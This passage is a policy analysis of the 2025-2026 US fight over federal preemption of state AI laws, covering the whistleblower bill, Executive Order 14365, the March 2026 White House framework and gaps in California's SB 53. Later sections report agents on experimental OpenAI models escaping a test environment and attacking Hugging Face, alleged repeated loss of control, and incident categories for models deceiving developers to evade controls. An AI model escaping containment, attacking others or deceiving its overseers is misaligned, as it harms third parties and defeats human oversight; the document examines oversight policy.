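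Other opponents raised objections about timing that a good enough federal law would resolve. NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, argued against overriding the states "before a federal framework is even in place". The AFL-CIO argued that states must keep their authority because the federal government was failing to produce meaningful rules.

Supporters of preemption replied that a pause would give Congress time to write a federal framework. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sent that January, asked for a temporary ban while existing laws and federal agencies remained in place. A short ban would do less damage than a ten-year one, but the letter sets no length and does not say what should happen if the ban ends and Congress still has no framework.

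The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed preemption on substance. In a letter to Congress, it said its concerns would remain whether the ban came in the NDAA, a separate bill or an executive order, and urged members not to override stronger state laws. That objection applies to any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, however carefully Congress drafted it, but not to one that only set minimum standards.

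ARI's public statements combined the first and third kinds of objection. Gastfriend attacked the haste and listed the state laws at stake, on children's safety, workers facing automation and deepfakes of artists. He did not mention frontier models or repeat his colleague Brad Carson's June offer to discuss targeted preemption as part of a federal framework.

### The whistleblower letter

The December 2 letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws—Protecting the Rights of AI Whistleblowers* (2025), dealt more directly with severe risks from advanced AI, including AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Its individual signers included former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signers also considered a bargain in which Congress would override state AI laws and pass the AI Whistleblower Protection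 Act in return.

The signers did not name anyone who had proposed trading preemption for whistleblower protection, but such a trade was plausible. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, noted that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and had also been the driving force behind the summer's moratorium. The Act's Senate sponsors included Schatz and Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had defeated the moratorium. The safety groups ARI and Encode had also endorsed the Act in June 2025, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office.

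U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would forbid employers to punish current or former workers, including contractors, for reporting any of three things:

1. a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
2. a "failure to appropriately respond" to a serious and specific danger that AI creates for the public or for national security;
3. a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

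A worker who reasonably believed that one of these had occurred could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a responsible person inside the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided the case within 180 days, go to federal court. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

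The signers supported the Act but called it "in no way a fair exchange for sweeping preemption of state AI authority". They argued that state AI laws define what an employee can report, so without those laws workers would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They wrote that the Act can reach its full potential only if meaningful AI laws are in place.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act protects workers who report violations of federal law. Breaking a state AI law is not by itself such a violation, so Congress could void every state AI law without narrowing what the Act lets workers report. Workers would, however, lose the protection that state whistleblower laws give to people who report breaches of state AI rules.

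The second item on the Act's list does not depend on any other law. Bullock and Arnold consider it the most important part and give a hypothetical example. A company finds in testing that its new model can be tricked into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. It is doubtful that the company has broken any law, or that an employee fired for telling the government could win a case. The Act would protect that employee, with or without state AI laws.

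The signers praised SB 53 for protecting employees who report catastrophic risks "even when no specific law has been broken", and listed that protection among the things preemption would destroy. The Act would replace much of that protection and in some ways go further, since it would apply in every state, cover employers of every size and protect reports of dangers below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

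The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) also has gaps. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not protect people who report highly speculative future harms, or who go to the press or a watchdog group. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI and CARMA, two organizations that work on AI whistleblowing and risk, recommends deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" because the bill does not define them. The company in the example did respond, though badly, so an employee would need reasonable grounds to believe both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate.

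The signers' argument about enforcement was stronger. A report helps most when the recipient can act on it. Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012, as evidence that insiders are useful even in a well-regulated industry. But the commission pays those awards when a tip leads to successful enforcement, and it has a large body of securities law to enforce. An official who learned of the dangerous model in the example might have no rule to apply. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could at least check the company's conduct against its published safety framework and seek a fine.

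The bargain would therefore have been a poor one, though mainly for a reason the signers did not stress. The Act only requires companies not to retaliate against whistleblowers. It would be a fair replacement for state whistleblower rules, but the states would also have given up laws on safety frameworks, incident reports, hiring, deepfakes and chatbots, along with the power to pass new ones. There was also little reason to make concessions for the Act in mid-2025, when Bullock and Arnold thought it as likely to pass as any AI bill they had seen and had noticed no real industry opposition. But in 2026 Smulison reported for the National Whistleblower Center, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, that both versions were still pending.

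### The removal

The whistleblower letter came too late to affect the outcome. On the day it was sent, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking at other places for it. House and Senate leaders released the compromise bill without preemption that weekend, according to *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025).

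Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to the lack of a meaningful federal standard and declared preemption without one "dead in the water". That explains why moderate Democrats and some Republicans did not support the ban. But Congress never voted on it, and most of what happened has a simpler explanation. The ban needed Democratic votes in the Senate, the armed services committees resisted it, and, as Everett reported, congressional leaders would not let a fight over AI sink the defense bill. They might have dropped a ban that came with modest federal standards for the same reasons.

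The attempt to override state laws continued after Scalise's retreat. Everett had written on December 1 that Trump might act alone if Congress dropped the ban, and a draft executive order was already circulating.

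## The December 2025 executive order and the White House framework of March 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after congressional leaders decided to leave preemption out of the defense bill. He could not override state AI laws himself, so he told federal agencies to sue states, put their funding at risk and look for existing powers that might preempt state rules. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a short list of what it wanted in a preemption law. In the order, Trump had asked one agency to consider a disclosure standard for AI models, but neither document contained a substantive safety rule for frontier developers.

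### Six instructions

The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the order in full. Trump issued six main instructions:

1. The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
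3. Commerce was also to bar the states on that list from part of the $42 billion broadband program. Other agencies were to see whether they could put similar conditions on their own grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its governing statute overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
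6. Two White House advisers were to write a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that preempts state laws.

None of this repeals a state law. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Trump did not claim it would. A state AI law stays in force until Congress overrides it, a court blocks it or the state repeals it. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not displace any state law, because the Justice Department must still sue and win an injunction.

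The order's language on disclosure was the most threatening to safety groups, since the state frontier laws consist largely of duties to publish and report. A draft leaked in November had criticized SB 53 and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, but the White House cut both passages. Bullock thought the cuts lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

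### What the agencies did

| Instruction | Deadline | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10 | In place on January 9; the Justice Department later backed two lawsuits by xAI |
| List of onerous laws | March 11 | Still missing in late April |
| Broadband conditions | March 11 | Still missing in late September |
| FTC statement | March 11 | Draft open for comment until July 31 |
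| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | On hold in April for lack of the list |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Out on March 20 |

The attorney general created the task force in a January 9 memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's law was the only state AI law Trump had named in the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

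Colorado's attorney general quickly agreed not to enforce the state's AI Act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the legislature had repealed the disputed provision, Stateline reported. The executive order only partly explains these concessions. Colorado had postponed the law months before Trump issued the order, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the law, disliked it enough to support broad federal preemption.

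The second case concerned Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. Legislators had passed the ban almost unanimously, and xAI sued three days before it took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a brief that cited the order, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. The department complained that Minnesota defined intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the ban could cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national security.

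Neither case involved a frontier safety law. Both began with a company that objected to a state law, and frontier developers have less reason to object to SB 53, which Bullock describes as requiring the kind of safety protocols they already publish. The First Amendment argument about disclosure could still threaten the existing frontier laws, which compel speech by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. It would be less of a threat to a substantive safety rule, because requiring adequate safeguards regulates conduct.

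The threat to withhold broadband money was potentially the most powerful part of the order. It covered up to $21 billion that states could spend on purposes other than building networks, such as helping people to get online. The order threatened any state that had a disfavored AI law, whereas the final versions of the 2025 moratorium bound only states that took new money. Bullock expected the threat to matter most in conservative states with small budgets and large rural populations, since California and New York could afford to lose the money.

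It is unclear whether Commerce could lawfully withhold the funds. Congress set a formula for distributing them and did not mention AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a comparable attempt by the Transportation Department to require states that receive grants to help enforce immigration law. But Congress gave the broadband program unusual protection from lawsuits. In suits under the program's own statute, a court can overturn a funding decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock concluded that no one knew who would win, and that the prospect of years of delay might discourage some states anyway.

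Commerce has not yet tested this. Arielle Roth, who runs the broadband program, told a House subcommittee in June that she had made "no final decision" about the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported in late September that senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on how states could spend the money. The delay affected states with and without AI laws, and Roth's agency attributed it to a review of public comments on how to use the funds, so the dispute over AI may not have been the cause.

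The FTC's draft statement also targeted Colorado. The FTC argued that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly distorts a model's answers to serve an ideological goal, and that a state law forcing a company to do this is "impliedly preempted" because it conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) confirms that the proposal carried out Trump's instruction.

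Bullock had already found two faults in this theory. First, Colorado banned only discrimination that was "unlawful", and nothing in its act required a false answer. Second, a company could avoid deceiving anyone by telling users how it had adjusted the model. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state laws (EPIC 2026). Even if the FTC were right, its theory would not cover the main duties in SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework without changing its model's answers.

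The FCC's task was closer to safety groups' concerns, since a federal disclosure standard could have replaced the reports that California and New York require. But the FCC probably lacks the power to adopt one, because Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) notes that the FCC did not have to start until Commerce had published its list.

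The White House had more immediate influence by lobbying state legislators directly. Axios reported that officials were calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills the White House disliked. Elsewhere the order did little to stop new laws. By June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its frontier law, with the audit requirement, in July.

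### ARI's objections and the legal defense

ARI attacked the order's legal basis and its lack of federal rules. In *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, MacKenzie quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as predicting that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". Carson said it relied on a "flimsy and overly broad interpretation" of the Commerce Clause that venture capitalists had "cooked up" in the previous six months.

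The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI laws violate it. The firm relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A developer sells the same model across the country, so New York's rules can affect customers in Texas. Andreessen Horowitz contended that a law such as the RAISE Act is unlikely to make New Yorkers much safer. If so, even a moderate burden could be excessive.

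Bullock's reply rests mainly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state. He reads the majority as holding that the doctrine generally forbids only laws that deliberately favor a state's own businesses. California's frontier law does not do that, and several of the companies it regulates most heavily are Californian. *Pike* is not much help to the challengers either. In that case, the Court struck down a rule that Arizona cantaloupes be packed in Arizona, but stressed that it was not dealing with a safety law. Judges usually leave it to legislators to decide questions such as whether the RAISE Act makes people safer.

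Carson was therefore probably right that the argument is weak, although only its use against AI laws is new. His prediction about the courts has not come true so far, because the order mostly stalled before reaching them. Trump told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows. This makes the order itself hard to challenge, so states have to wait for an agency to take a specific action. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on equal protection instead of the Commerce Clause.

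Carson also complained, accurately, that the order attacked state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level". Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but told agencies to act against state laws until Congress passed one. In June 2025, Carson had offered to discuss preemption on the condition that it came with a federal framework.

Others would have objected to preemption even if federal safety rules had come first. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, said in the group's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that Congress could set "a strong floor" and leave states free to deal with new risks.

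### The framework of March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children. They could also decide where companies build data centers and set rules for their own use of AI.

The White House then listed three things that states should not be allowed to do:

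- regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security;
- "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI;
- penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

The first ban would almost certainly override the three state frontier laws, whose main duties apply to companies because they develop powerful models. The third ban would affect other laws too, and could conflict with the White House's exception for generally applicable law. If a developer negligently released a model that helped a criminal attack a hospital's computers, a state court might hold the developer partly responsible under ordinary negligence law. The White House says it wants to preserve that law, but the ruling would arguably penalize the developer for a third party's crime.

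The framework's exception for child safety laws is also narrower than the one in the order. In December Trump said the recommendation would not preempt state laws on "child safety protections". In March the White House promised to exempt only generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A state law written specifically for chatbots that talk to children might not qualify.

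The framework offered more than the 2025 moratorium. The White House asked Congress to require that AI services likely to attract minors check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also sought protection against higher household electricity bills, a possible federal right to control AI copies of one's voice or face, and a way for people to seek redress if federal agencies censor AI platforms. In principle, these proposals would address some of the wider coalition's complaints.

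On frontier models, however, the White House proposed no duties for companies and no published safety frameworks, incident reports, testing or audits. It asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand what the models can do and that they make plans "to mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. It also told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

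### A gap that supporters also saw

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors a national framework with preemption, welcomed the proposal as a "major step forward". But its *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) noted that the White House had not asked for transparency or safety testing from frontier companies, or for whistleblower protection. It said these measures are common in the California and New York laws, and urged Congress to adopt national disclosure rules soon. The foundation valued the passage on national security agencies more than the framework's critics did, because it wanted Congress to fund expert bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models.

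ARI and FLI rejected the framework outright. "This is Mad Max for the AI industry," Carson said, according to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. He objected most that the framework combined a ban on state AI laws with advice to Congress not to create "open-ended" liability for harm to children. His claim that companies would face "no accountability" was overstated, since the same press release acknowledged that generally applicable laws would still cover AI. His statement did not mention frontier risks, although the framework's omissions on those risks were at least as large.

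FLI's Michael Kleinman came closer to those risks when he warned that AI "threatens to replace humans wholesale". He said that a framework with preemption but "without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans" (Jones 2026, in *Statement*). This wording leaves room for a federal law with such guardrails, but Kleinman did not say what would count as meaningful. This matters because the Foundation for American Innovation's remedy, a national disclosure law, would fill much of the gap without requiring any particular level of safety.

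The framework deserves a more mixed verdict than either group gave it. The White House had accepted that Congress must pass a law, and that a few child safety rules would not be enough to get one passed. Its proposal to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies over content was also valuable, although the Foundation for American Innovation saw some irony in it because the administration was in court with Anthropic over alleged coercion that same week. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk could have supported much of the framework if it had exempted state frontier laws. Without that exemption, it would have removed the only laws written for such risks and put almost nothing in their place. A House Republican draft bill later in 2026 offered more in return for preemption.

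### How unpopular preemption is

FLI also argued that Americans reject preemption. Jones called it "insanely unpopular" and wrote that "poll after poll" had shown that only Big Tech supports it, but he named no poll. His other evidence was the Senate's 99–1 vote, which overstates the opposition.

In a poll that Common Sense Media published during the fight over the moratorium, a clear majority of voters opposed it, but about four in ten either supported it or had no firm opinion. The poll's leading wording may also have inflated the opposition.

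The respondents were also judging a ten-year ban with no federal rules. By 2026, the White House said it wanted a law that would preempt some state rules and replace them with federal ones. Support for such a law could be very different, and their answers don't measure it. Bullock observes that people like the idea of a federal AI policy considerably more than the idea of stopping states from making their own, and he thinks this is why advocates of preemption prefer to call it a "federal framework". Jones similarly pointed out that the White House had left preemption out of its press release.

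More recent evidence shows that voters care about AI, but it doesn't show what they think of preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily with them. Democrats won both chambers, but a voter angry about a data center may have no view on whether Congress or a state should regulate frontier models.

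Polis, retailers, startups and several think tanks also supported preemption, so the claim that only Big Tech favors it is wrong. The polling gives FLI good grounds to say that most voters disliked the 2025 moratorium. To show that they would also reject preemption paired with a federal disclosure law, FLI would need a poll that described both parts of that proposal.

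## California's disclosure law as a national standard: what safety groups say it lacks

The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a national disclosure law to fill the gap in the White House framework of March 2026. California's SB 53 was the obvious model, but ARI had already argued against copying it. On November 21, 2025, while House leaders were trying to put preemption into the defense bill, ARI published a short memo, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The memo called the law "a good first step for transparency" but said it lacked four things a federal law would need.

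| Missing element | What SB 53 has instead | What ARI wants from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fines for a company that breaks its own safety framework, but no routine check | Robust checks by a third party |
| Standards | A duty to publish a framework, with no minimum level of safety | Federal agencies that can set standards and hold companies to them |
| A way to update the law | A yearly state report that recommends changes to the legislature | An agency that can change which developers are covered and what they must report |
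| Emergency response | Incident reports to the state | Federal experts with legal authority to act on an imminent catastrophic risk |

Two of these gaps were created by amendments to SB 53 before it became law. The California Assembly committee analysis shows that the amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Governor Newsom, who signed it, said that it "does a little, not enough", a remark that ARI quoted.

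### Whether anyone can check

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but nobody routinely checks that it does. ARI expected the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so it would catch only fairly egregious cases. ARI cited a report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned from three California academics, who warned that, as with tobacco, "companies can distort public understanding despite available evidence".

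The tobacco comparison only partly fits. Cigarette makers denied dangers they knew about, and SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But such a ban works only if someone can find out the truth, which for tobacco took decades of leaks and lawsuits.

Outsiders can easily check some of the duties in SB 53. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and compare it with what the company publishes about each new model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has done this with OpenAI. In February 2026, it accused the company for the first time of breaking SB 53, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

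*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group's second complaint, in September, was about OpenAI's new framework. In the framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it would put the model in one of three tiers, each with its own required safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports it published with them did not give a tier for any of the four risks.

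OpenAI again said it had complied. It had tested the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. It described the May document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit regulators' requirements. That does not explain the missing tiers, and the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

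The complaint looks well founded based on the published documents, but they don't show what OpenAI did internally. It may have assigned the tiers and failed to publish them, which would be a lapse in paperwork, or it may never have assessed the models for loss of control. An auditor with access to the company's records could determine which happened, unlike a nonprofit that can only read its website.

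The need for inspection is even clearer when a company does not know what its own models are doing, because it cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

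The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but if they are even roughly accurate, a state prosecutor with subpoena power struggled to learn what an auditor might have seen during routine work.

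### A framework that promises almost nothing

The second problem is that SB 53 sets no standard for what companies promise, and audits would not solve it. ARI argued that the law would allow a company to state, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that briefly discusses biological weapons. The company considers the danger remote, so it does not test its models for it and has no safeguards against it. Because SB 53 requires a framework to describe thresholds and safeguards, the attorney general could argue that a company without a threshold has not described one. The company would reply that it has described its approach, which involves no testing or safeguards. ARI is probably right that the company would win, because the legislature set no minimum.

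The company could then easily obey the rest of the law. It must follow its framework, which it would do by not testing. It must also publish a report with each new model, where it can state that it did not assess this risk.

Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a fine for a misleading statement if a company's staff had found that a model could help someone make a pathogen and the company still called the danger remote. The law excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. A company that never tests is less likely to have a finding that contradicts its statements, so it faces less risk of a fine on this point than a company that does test.

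If an employee discovered the danger after the model's release, the company would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce the risk, as ARI stressed. It might not have to tell the state either, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. An employee whose job includes managing such risks could go to the attorney general, and SB 53 would forbid the company to retaliate. The attorney general could not use SB 53 to have the model withdrawn, but could look for another law to use.

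Publishing the passage would still have consequences. Journalists and customers could read it, and legislators could react to it. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could show a jury that the company had considered the danger and decided to ignore it. A large company is therefore unlikely to be so blunt.

SB 53 makes companies' safety frameworks more likely to be vague. The attorney general can enforce every specific promise in a framework, so companies have a reason to make few of them. OpenAI's framework was fairly specific, which is why the Midas Project could find a breach. If OpenAI had promised only to take loss of control into account, its critics would have had nothing to compare with the release reports. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini.

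Under Illinois's audit rule, an auditor could examine the company in the example and correctly report that it had followed its framework by doing nothing. Verification is therefore worth much less without a standard. A strict standard is also hard for a state to enforce if it cannot check whether companies meet it.

### New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases

ARI pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a better rule. The legislature had passed it in June 2025, but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the bill would "bar model releases that pose certain risks". It would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon. It would also have required large developers to adopt appropriate safeguards.

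Under that rule, the developer in the example could not have used its framework as a defense, because the attorney general could have challenged the release itself and asked a court for an injunction and a penalty. The decision not to test would have counted heavily against the company, since a court deciding whether a risk was reasonable would consider what the company had done to measure it.

The state would still have had a difficult case to prove. Courts already judge unreasonable risk in negligence cases by weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. But they usually do this after an accident, when everyone knows what went wrong. In New York, the attorney general would have had to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster from a model that only its developer had examined closely. Expert witnesses could easily have disagreed about that chance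 by a factor of a hundred. A careful developer that found some danger in testing its model might not have known whether it could lawfully release the model.

The March 2026 amendments removed New York's release duty before it took effect, so courts will not get to rule on it. ARI's comparison was accurate when the group made it. Almost a year of evidence, most of it unfavorable, now shows how a disclosure law performs, but the problems of a release duty are still guesswork.

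ARI also described a more gradual route to a standard. Federal agencies could turn the best practices in companies' own frameworks into minimum requirements for all of them. If most developers came to test for biological risk, for example, an agency could require the rest to do so. Companies would then know the rule in advance, which they would not if the law only required them to act reasonably. However, this approach would depend on the agency's willingness to write the rule.

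### Promises and definitions that need to change

A developer can also drop a safety commitment. ARI objected that a company could do so "swiftly", even at the expense of public safety, by publishing an updated policy. The company must publish its reasons, but they don't need anyone's approval. For example, if a company had promised to test for biological risk and the tests were delaying its next model, it could delete the promise and release the model without the tests.

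The same freedom lets companies improve their frameworks quickly. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI started rewriting its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face. If the state had to approve every revision, companies would probably promise less. Congress could reduce this problem by letting companies strengthen a framework at will but making them wait, or ask permission, before weakening it. ARI did not go into that much detail.

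The definitions in the statute are harder to change, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a hole in them less than seven months after SB 53 took effect. None of California's disclosure or enforcement rules covered the attack, Constantin reports, citing Politico, and OpenAI made it public without being obliged to. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury;
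- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The agents injured nobody, and reaching five customer datasets falls far short of $1 billion in damage. Only SB 53's category on deception comes close to covering what they did, and it excludes tests designed to bring out deception. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

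In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by covering frontier models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but might not cover a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring, although OpenAI also asked for better protection of internal security controls.

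California can fix a gap like this with an ordinary bill. ARI noted that its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, while changing a federal law can take years "even when there is a general agreement on the need for a change". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, was still pending in 2026 despite support from both parties. If Congress had copied SB 53 at the end of 2025 and barred states from going further, only Congress could have extended the law to models in testing. ARI therefore wanted a federal agency to have the power to change which developers and incidents the law covers.

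ARI was vaguest about emergencies. SB 53 requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but gives the state no power to tell the developer what to do next. ARI wanted federal experts to plan for such dangers and respond to them with "appropriate legal authorities". It did not explain whether these would include the power to order a company to withdraw a model, or who would decide that a catastrophe was imminent.

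A government could abuse the power to shut down a company's main product at short notice by threatening to use it for political reasons. By March 2026 the Trump administration was already in court with Anthropic over alleged coercion. A workable version of this power would need to define emergencies narrowly and allow a quick appeal to a judge.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption on the complaint's front page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53, the state's AI disclosure law. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

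Bonta argues that OpenAI became a public nuisance by putting critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

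The state can seek more under these older laws than it could under SB 53, which provides only for fines when a framework is breached. In this case, California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, Xinhua reports.

Both sides of the preemption dispute can use the case. Safety groups can argue that California had a frontier AI law in force, suffered the kind of loss of control people had worried about, and had to go to court under statutes written for other purposes. Supporters of preemption can answer that generally applicable law evidently reaches a reckless developer, and that most of their proposals would leave such law in place.

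That answer is valid but limited, because the case is at an early stage and began four months after the attack. The case might also conflict with some preemption proposals. The White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development, and OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests unreleased models amounts to such regulation.

Disclosure helps the state's case in one respect, because a company that had published nothing would have been harder to accuse of deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

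### What disclosure does well

ARI granted that SB 53 lets the public and independent experts criticize what companies do, and that it holds developers to their own commitments. Before 2026, a company that had promised to test its models could quietly stop and risk only bad publicity. The Midas Project's complaints matter because a breach could now lead to a fine.

However, the law gives the public less information than its title suggests. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to the state government, which keeps them confidential. The California Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents in 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether developers are reporting anything or how well incident reporting works.

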